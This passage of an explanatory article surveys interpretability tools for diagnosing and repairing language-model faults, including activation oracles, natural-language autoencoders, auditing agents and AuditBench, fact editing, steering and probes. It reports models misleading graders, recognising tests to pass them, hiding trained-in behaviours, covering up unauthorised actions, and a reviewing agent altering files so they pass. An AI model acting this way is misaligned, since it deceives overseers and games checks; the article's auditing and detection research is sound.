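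They therefore tried a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should hardly change the model's output. A good grouping should put interchangeable heads together, and a standard score from −1 to 1 measures how well it does so. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did. Its groups averaged 0.03, compared with −0.28 for random groups and 0.21 for the experts' groups. The agent's results varied a lot from run to run, and its best grouping scored 0.12.

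### Models that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and a program adds an activation v from the studied model to the stream h at each placeholder:

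h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations of different sizes all arrive with the same strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about 1 million examples of three kinds. In some, the activations came from a conversation in which the model had hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the model's behaviour. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, it had to give the words just before or after the activations. Training took 10 hours on one H100 processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours on the newer H200 for one with 70 billion.

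The researchers then applied the oracles to models that other people had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of a small Gemma model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier method that looked inside the model managed 4%. In another test, a Llama model followed a coded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle scored 59% against the earlier method's 52%. The oracle's training had included no activations from fine-tuned models, so it had learned something general about reading activations.

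An oracle can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone. If an investigator asked what risk the asthma model had assigned to a patient, an oracle might recover the word "asthma" and answer "high" from its own medical knowledge, and the investigator would miss the fault.

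A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a paragraph z, and the reconstructor tries to recover h from the paragraph. Training minimises the average squared error, and researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

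FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

If the two averages are 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE is 0.7. Training cannot start from plain copies, because the verbaliser then writes nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards paragraphs that lead to good reconstructions, then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

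### A fault traced to its training data, and some invented details

NLAs helped Anthropic find a real fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA's paragraphs mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. In five such conversations, the paragraphs persistently named the language the model was about to use and hardly any other foreign language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples.

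In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The paragraphs suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance, and an attribution graph supported this. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, paragraphs from one training example described an attempt to mislead a grader. The model had used a forbidden type of macro in a program, then added a line stating that it had not. Its visible text contained no reasoning about misleading the grader.

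NLAs also revealed when Opus 4.6 represented a task as a test without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each answer and flagged the answer if any of the NLA's paragraphs about them mentioned testing. This method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The method can miss obvious cases. In one evaluation where the model sometimes said it suspected a test, the method flagged fewer answers than a text search did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

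The paragraphs contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Statements about the general theme and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the paragraphs for repeated themes and confirm important findings by other methods. They found made-up answers from oracles harder to recognise, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question. When asked why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording a question could also shift an oracle's scores by 10%.

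Good reconstruction does not prove that a paragraph is true, because the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the paragraphs, reordered their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording. But in artificial tests with known answers, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs trained together consistently came to rely on false statements. Paraphrasing might not expose this kind of code, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the false statements.

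NLAs also take a lot of computation. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 processor-hours. Reading one activation then means generating about 500 tokens of text, so reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation takes about 5 million. An investigator with a longer transcript has to choose which positions to read.

### Agents that run the whole investigation

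In 2025 Anthropic gave an agent the same task as the human teams in the auditing contest, with tools for chatting to the model, searching its training data and examining SAE features. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its first hypothesis. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If single attempts were independent, 17 of them would give a 90% chance that at least one was right, but somebody would then have to pick out about two correct reports from 15 wrong ones. The developers had used this contest while building the agent, so it may do worse elsewhere.

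Two companion agents had narrower jobs. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and 88% of its tests measured what they should. The other held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the contest with a newer agent and an NLA. The agent could now find the cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs did not help. The researchers had made the NLA from a copy of the model under investigation, so the NLA's parameters contained some information from the invented documents. The choice of layer also mattered, because an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models.

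Extra data sometimes made the agents perform worse. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could also search the later stages. The agents with more data assumed that the problem had started in the later stages and spent their time there.

A single contest cannot show which tools are generally useful. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 56 models, made by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, secret political loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Further training taught the models not to confess. An agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 audits in total. It could submit up to ten guesses per audit, and succeeded if any of them described the behaviour.

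| Tools | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | About 37% success |
| Black-box tools in which a helper model generates many varied prompts | Above 50% for the best two |
| Activation oracles | Best white-box tool; better than conversation on 8 of 14 behaviours in one group of models |
| Steering the model's activations | Better than conversation on 6 behaviours |
| SAEs and the logit lens | Limited help |

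White-box tools helped mainly with easier models, such as those that had learned their behaviour from invented documents. Some of these gains were large. In audits of one model, the agent detected opposition to AI regulation 88% of the time with an activation oracle and never without it. The successful black-box tools worked by varying the prompts. One model gave enthusiastic feedback only to Anthropic researchers, so ordinary questions revealed nothing. When the agent had the model write messages from imagined users, some of these users said they worked at Anthropic, and the model flattered them. This approach suits behaviours that show up in conversation, as all 14 did, but it would help less with a fault that needs a trigger nobody thinks of.

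Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons. First, agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. Second, they followed false leads and could not tell which of many SAE features mattered. Third, even when they saw the hidden behaviour, they sometimes dismissed it as incidental. The agents failed more from poor judgement than from lack of access, and human auditors make similar mistakes.

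### Reviewing what the agents report

In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that agents could already run the experiments, and that the bottleneck had become reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. Some agents reported ablation studies that did not appear in their code. One "validated" a circuit without running the model, by checking whether each component was on the agent's own list of components.

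Tan's group built another agent, MechEvalAgent, to catch such problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The agent examines a project's plan, code, data and report. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, reruns the experiments, and tests whether the finding holds for new data or another model. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 interpretability projects: 20 by AI agents (ten replications and ten open-ended studies) and ten by people. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure.

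Some of these failures would mislead anyone who read only the report. An agent that studied the name task concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another project's report gave a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit but omitted that this came from only the first 20 examples; on the full data, the correlation was 0.72. In a third, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components.

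Human experts and MechEvalAgent reviewed the same projects using the same checklists. The experts found 87 failures, and the agent found 67 of these plus 51 others. If all 51 are genuine, the experts found 63% of the 138 known failures and the agent found 86%. But the comparison favours the agent, because it ran three times on each project and a failure found in any run counted, while only one expert reviewed each project. Some disagreements also came from different readings of the checklist. The experts, who were authors of the paper, rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

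Running the code was essential. The full version of the agent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, while versions that could only read the report, or read the code without running it, averaged about 45%.

The reviewing agent needs supervision too. In early runs it sometimes changed the files it was supposed to check so that they would pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access and tracked every change, but it still occasionally altered code it was told to rerun unchanged. Tan said nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent that evaluates others.

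### Costs and the remaining human work

Published costs cover different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the total:

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Describe one neuron with a specially trained model | About $0.046 |
| Describe one SAE feature with an agent that runs experiments | $0.39 to $1.70 |
| Explain one component of a known circuit | 14.2 tool calls |
| Train an activation oracle | 10 H100-hours (8 billion parameters) to 90 H200-hours (70 billion) |
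| Train an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter model | 576 H100-hours |
| Review one project | Under 30 minutes for an agent's work and about an hour for a person's; human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours |

Describing the 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would cost about $60,000 at $0.046 each. Human ratings would cost nearly $5 million at the price Zimmermann and colleagues estimated. Using an agent that tests its descriptions would cost between $500,000 and $2.2 million, if neurons cost as much to describe as SAE features. Labelling therefore no longer needs large numbers of people, though a company may reasonably label only the neurons involved in a particular failure.

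People still set up most of these investigations. Haklay and colleagues chose the prompts and supplied the components, and in the Opus 4.6 audit researchers decided which strange answers to pursue. People also had to calibrate the automatic graders. Two researchers marked 186 NLA paragraphs by hand to check the test-awareness grader, and 22 audit reports to adjust the grader that decided whether an agent had found the cause.

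Human reviewers remain better at judging whether a result supports the report's claim. In Bai and colleagues' study, the 20 failures that only people found involved interpretation and scope. In one, an agent reported a neuron's effect as +0.13 for a whole set of language tasks, but the number came from translation alone. The code ran correctly, so a reviewer had to notice that the claim was broader than the experiment.

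Directing agents is also a skill. In *You and your research agent*, Goodfire says that all its researchers and engineers use AI tools daily and have spent significant time practising working with them. An expert with this skill may be able to investigate many more faults than before, but a beginner who can't spot unsupported conclusions will receive more of them in less time.

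## Repairing the fault, and when a simpler method does better

A developer who knows where a fault lies can edit the parameters responsible, adjust the activations while the model runs, or correct the training data and retrain. If no repair seems safe enough, the developer can leave the model unchanged and watch for the fault to recur. Some of these options require little knowledge of where the fault lies, and in several comparisons a very simple method has matched or outperformed an elaborate one.

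### Rewriting one entry in a lookup table

After causal tracing had pointed Kevin Meng and colleagues to the early-middle layers, they edited facts there with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the second matrix in a block of neurons, W, as a lookup table. The key, k, is the list of the neurons' activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The value is Wk, which the block adds to the residual stream. An edit has three steps:

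1. Run the model on several texts that mention the subject, and average the activations to get the key k*.
2. Use gradients to search for a value v* that would make the model give the new answer.
3. Change W so that it turns k* into v* and disturbs other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Each entry of C is the product of two neurons' activations, averaged over ordinary text. The edit has rank one because each entry in the change to W is the product of one number from each of two lists. In GPT-2 small, the lists contain 768 and 3,072 numbers, so 3,840 numbers are enough to specify the change to W, which has about 2.4 million parameters.

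Suppose a block in the asthma model had only two neurons and produced one number, the level of risk. Both neurons have an activation of 1 on "asthma", and the edit has to raise the risk by 5. Splitting the change evenly would add 2.5 to each neuron's weight. If the first neuron's average squared activation in ordinary text is ten times the second's, and the average product of the two activations is zero, the formula adds 0.45 to the first weight and 4.55 to the second. A text that activates only the first neuron is now wrong by 0.45 instead of 2.5, but one that activates only the second is wrong by 4.55. The formula therefore reduces errors on common inputs but increases them on rare ones, where a developer is less likely to notice them.

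### Why tracing did not pick the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing helps in choosing which layer to edit. They traced facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited the same facts at different layers. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer had almost no relation to how well an edit there worked. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but once the layer was known, the tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to predicting the edit's success. Across other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact, tracing helped noticeably only when the edit had to make the model recall the true fact despite noise in the subject. That task closely resembles the tracing experiment, and even there the gain was small.

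Tracing shows which activations can restore an answer, while an edit only has to outweigh whatever the rest of the network adds. Suppose that layers 3 to 5 of the asthma model contribute −3 to the logit difference between "high" and "low", and everything else contributes +1, for a total of −2. Removing the faulty contribution leaves +1, which corrects the answer. An edit to layer 7 that adds 5 raises the total to +3, which corrects the answer by a wider margin but leaves the faulty rule in place. If other notes describe asthma in words that don't match the edit's key, the model will answer "low" again.

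An edit to a fact may also work in more than one place. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, which helps to explain why the researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong.

Meng's group later spread its edits over several layers in a method called MEMIT, which can change thousands of facts at once. Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that a long series of edits with MEMIT or the group's earlier method makes a model gradually forget earlier edits and other facts, and then abruptly lose its abilities. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023) tested whether an edit carries over to related facts. For example, if an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place it in Italy. The editing methods often failed this test, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

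Deleting a fact is harder than replacing it. Vaidehi Patil and colleagues (2023) recovered supposedly deleted facts from edited models 38% of the time, partly by reading the intermediate layers. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Where the forgetting carried over to new questions, it seemed to work like a backdoor, a behaviour that a certain kind of input switches on.

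Locating knowledge can still make a repair more durable. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Phillip Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared editing the components that look up a fact with editing components chosen by their effect on the output. Edits at the lookup stage held up better when the question took another form, and were harder to undo by further training. Hase's negative result is therefore limited to one way of locating a fact and to a test of whether the answer changes. A developer who also cares whether the old answer can return has more reason to find where the fact is looked up.

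### Steering the activations

A steering vector leaves the parameters alone and shifts the residual stream while the model runs. The usual recipe is to take a difference of averages, like the one behind the sleeper-agent probe, and add a multiple of it to the stream:

v = average h (with the property) − average h (without it)

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the property and a negative one weakens it. The developer can switch the vector off at any time, but can undo an edit to the parameters only if somebody has kept the old ones.

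Anthropic used this method before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. In tests of whether the model would behave badly, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt like "you're in a test" and one like "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to roughly 8%. The researchers needed only one pair of prompts, and directions from SAEs did no better.

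This repaired the test by making an existing fault visible, but it did not remove the fault. The result is also hard to interpret, because an intervention that simply damaged the model might have made it behave worse too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. One way to check is to subtract random vectors of the same length and see whether the rate rises as much.

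Steering can also disturb inputs that needed no correction. Suppose activations average 3.0 along v in tests and 0.5 in ordinary conversations. Subtracting v shifts every activation down by 2.5, which makes a test look like an ordinary conversation but moves an ordinary conversation to −2.0, a position the model may never reach by itself.

A neuron has a safeguard against this, because it adds its fixed list of numbers to the stream only in the contexts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector with a built-in condition. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons by the passages that activated them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they made more likely. Steering open-weight models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as methods that need training.

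Choosing a direction by its label can go wrong even when the label is accurate. Researchers at Anthropic give the example of two features that both respond to "green" and are both active on a prompt. Only one affects the answer, because the two connect to different later features. Ranking a feature's connections to later features by how often both features are active together helped to tell such features apart. The ranking also made a language model modestly better at predicting which feature would have a steering effect.

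### A simple probe against a sparse autoencoder

In the best-known comparison between an elaborate method and a simple one, published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect users with harmful intentions from a model's activations. They chose this task because they thought SAEs might have an advantage. A linear probe can use any pattern in thousands of activations, including accidental ones, whereas a classifier limited to a few readable SAE features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns and might cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

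They studied Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which were harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safety training. They tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something harmless, such as rewriting it in capital letters, so a classifier that just spotted alarming words would wrongly flag them.

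The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A group of about 20 features did well on new prompts of the same kind but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations did significantly worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information needed for the task. The researchers could not tell whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent or the SAE had failed to learn it.

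SAEs did help with one part of the project, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to look for brackets, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could also reveal accidental patterns and poor data. Their post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

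Anthropic's results are a little more favourable to features. In a study of classifiers for text about biological weapons, features had advantages over raw activations in a few situations. But they made the system much more complicated, and the researchers considered raw activations a strong alternative where accuracy mattered most.

Both approaches need labelled examples, and a developer who has just discovered a fault may have only one example. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons chosen without any labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A developer could start with neurons and switch to a probe once there are enough examples to train one.

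### Correcting the data, and watching for a recurrence

Retraining on corrected data is the most direct repair when the model has learned something wrong from its training data. It suits the asthma rule, because the hospital records caused the mistake and would cause it again in the next model. It also suits the Russian answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which researchers traced to half-translated training examples.

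Extra training data can also counteract a problem that has no single bad source. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI partway through training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Developers can do this without knowing which components produce the behaviour, but they don't learn why the remaining 9% persists.

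When a fault appears after fine-tuning, comparing the model with its earlier version may reveal the cause with little work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two models' activations on the first few tokens of random text unrelated to the fine-tuning. The average difference still indicates what the fine-tuning was about, and adding it to the activations as a steering vector makes the model write text that resembles the training examples. This works for training on a narrow subject, but a fault from broader training may leave a fainter trace.

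Shone and Dunlap made a similar comparison, neuron by neuron, of models before and after fine-tuning. Their test models had hidden triggers, broad bad behaviour learned from narrow training, or traits picked up from another model's apparently unrelated output. Fine-tuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours from the parameters. The auditor needs the earlier version of the model, which the developer always has but an outsider may not.

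If the cause remains unknown, or a repair may not last, the developer can monitor the model instead. A probe suits this well because it adds very little computation to a run. But faults are usually rare, so most of its alarms may be false. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations contain the fault, and a probe catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, only 99 of them real. A slower classifier with the same error rates could then check just the flagged conversations. If its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 200 alarms would remain, roughly half of them real. According to the January 2026 highlights, such combinations can greatly reduce both computation and errors.

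### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Smith and colleagues had reasons beyond a single experiment to doubt SAEs. Other groups had found disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget things they had learned, and most of the successes involved simple concepts or artificial settings. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they do better than other methods. DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs in its toolkit, and was particularly hopeful about using them to explore unexplained failures.

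In December 2025, eight members of the team set out a wider change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had been disappointed by their own and other people's progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks. SAEs still left large errors that showed no sign of going away. Backup components made it hard to get clear results from switching parts off. Models also increasingly worked through long conversations and used outside tools, which made their behaviour harder to explain.

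They propose judging research by proxy tasks instead, measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a more important future goal. One example is stopping Sonnet 4.5 from recognising when it is being tested, because people will need to do the same with more capable models. They advise researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering or probing, and to develop something more complicated only when these fail. Open-ended exploration is still welcome, but the team tries to stop after about two weeks and find a task that can test what it has learned.

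Nanda's more specific rule is that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the investigator already knows which concept to detect or change. The results of the auditing contest and AuditBench only partly fit this rule, since SAEs gave little clear advantage even though the auditors did not know what they were looking for.

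One commenter on the Alignment Forum objected to the post, arguing that important discoveries usually come from curiosity and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. The commenter added that judging work by its likely impact within ten years would discourage anybody from attempting a deep theory of intelligence. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps and that people can reduce risk substantially without such a theory. Another sceptic welcomed the change but thought the earlier approach's failure had been entirely foreseeable.

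*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who look inside a model do extra work, and then have their results judged against methods that skip it. The research that continues is whatever scores well, even if it explains little. The probe in DeepMind's experiment fits this description, since it detected harmful requests almost perfectly but revealed nothing about how the model recognises them. That is enough for a developer who only wants to block such requests, but not for someone who needs to know why a model failed. For that person, the proxy task should measure the explanation itself, for instance by asking which small change to the prompt will stop the failure.

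DeepMind's team accepts such proxy tasks but warns against trusting any of them too far. It gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception altogether.

### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's team moved in the same direction over the following year. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey names two main applications: monitoring for misaligned behaviour that the model does not put into words, and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The concern about Claude Mythos 5.2's unwritten reasoning is part of the reason for the monitoring. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

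The second application is investigating real incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. According to Lindsey, investigations of these cases often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced the decision. Anthropic's interpretability researchers have therefore spent much of their recent effort on these investigations and on explaining the causes to the public.

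The update does not call the team's earlier goal of full understanding a mistake. The team continues basic research on how models think and generalise, now at several levels of detail instead of only the smallest parts. DeepMind's post, by contrast, describes near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach", although it does not rule out success with more time and money. The two laboratories now agree more about what to do next than about whether the original goal is achievable.

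### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to make the network easier to understand from the start. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described how to do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training update, they kept only the largest parameters in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. An investigator looking for the connections that matter therefore has far fewer to check than in an ordinary network.

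The researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed every component they could without losing the behaviour. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. If the model used the wrong mark, an investigator would have only these few steps to check.

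These sparse models took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because AI processors handle matrices with scattered zeros inefficiently. At that rate, matching an ordinary model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Larger sparse models offered a better balance between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. They also made early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing a readable part of the first would produce a corresponding change in the second. If that worked at scale, a developer could use a sparse model to investigate a commercial one without replacing it.

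A month later, DeepMind's team saw no sign that any inherently readable design would become efficient enough for the most advanced models. Research has continued, and the survey by Barez and colleagues covers five lines of it, including training that limits the number of active features and training that limits attention. For now, inherently readable designs make most sense for small models with narrow tasks, where a readable circuit may be worth the extra computing.

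### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what the developer already knows about the fault. If the developer can name the faulty behaviour and has examples of it, simple methods are usually the best place to start. Tools that break activations into features or describe them in words are more useful when the failure is real but nobody can explain it.

| Fault | Where to start | If that isn't enough | Likely repair |
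|---|---|---|---|
| The network trains badly or not at all | Checks on each layer's values and gradients | Change one setting at a time and retrain | Correct the code or setting |
| One wrong or outdated fact | State the correct fact in the prompt | Find where the model looks the fact up | Edit the parameters, then test related facts and new wordings |
| A wrong rule learned from the data | Matched prompts and a search of the training data | Activation patching, then a circuit or attribution graph | Correct the data and retrain |
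| A known unwanted behaviour | Change the prompt, or train a probe on examples | A steering vector, with random vectors as a control | Further training, with the probe kept as a monitor |
| A fault that appeared after fine-tuning | Compare activations with the earlier version | Compare individual neurons | Remove the responsible examples and repeat the fine-tuning |
| A strange failure with no obvious cause | Read the written reasoning and vary the prompt | SAE features, or a tool that describes activations in words | Depends on the cause, which often lies in the training data |
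| A hidden trigger that nobody has seen | Many varied prompts, including ones written by AI agents | Search the training data and the model's features | Retrain if the trigger is found; otherwise keep monitoring |
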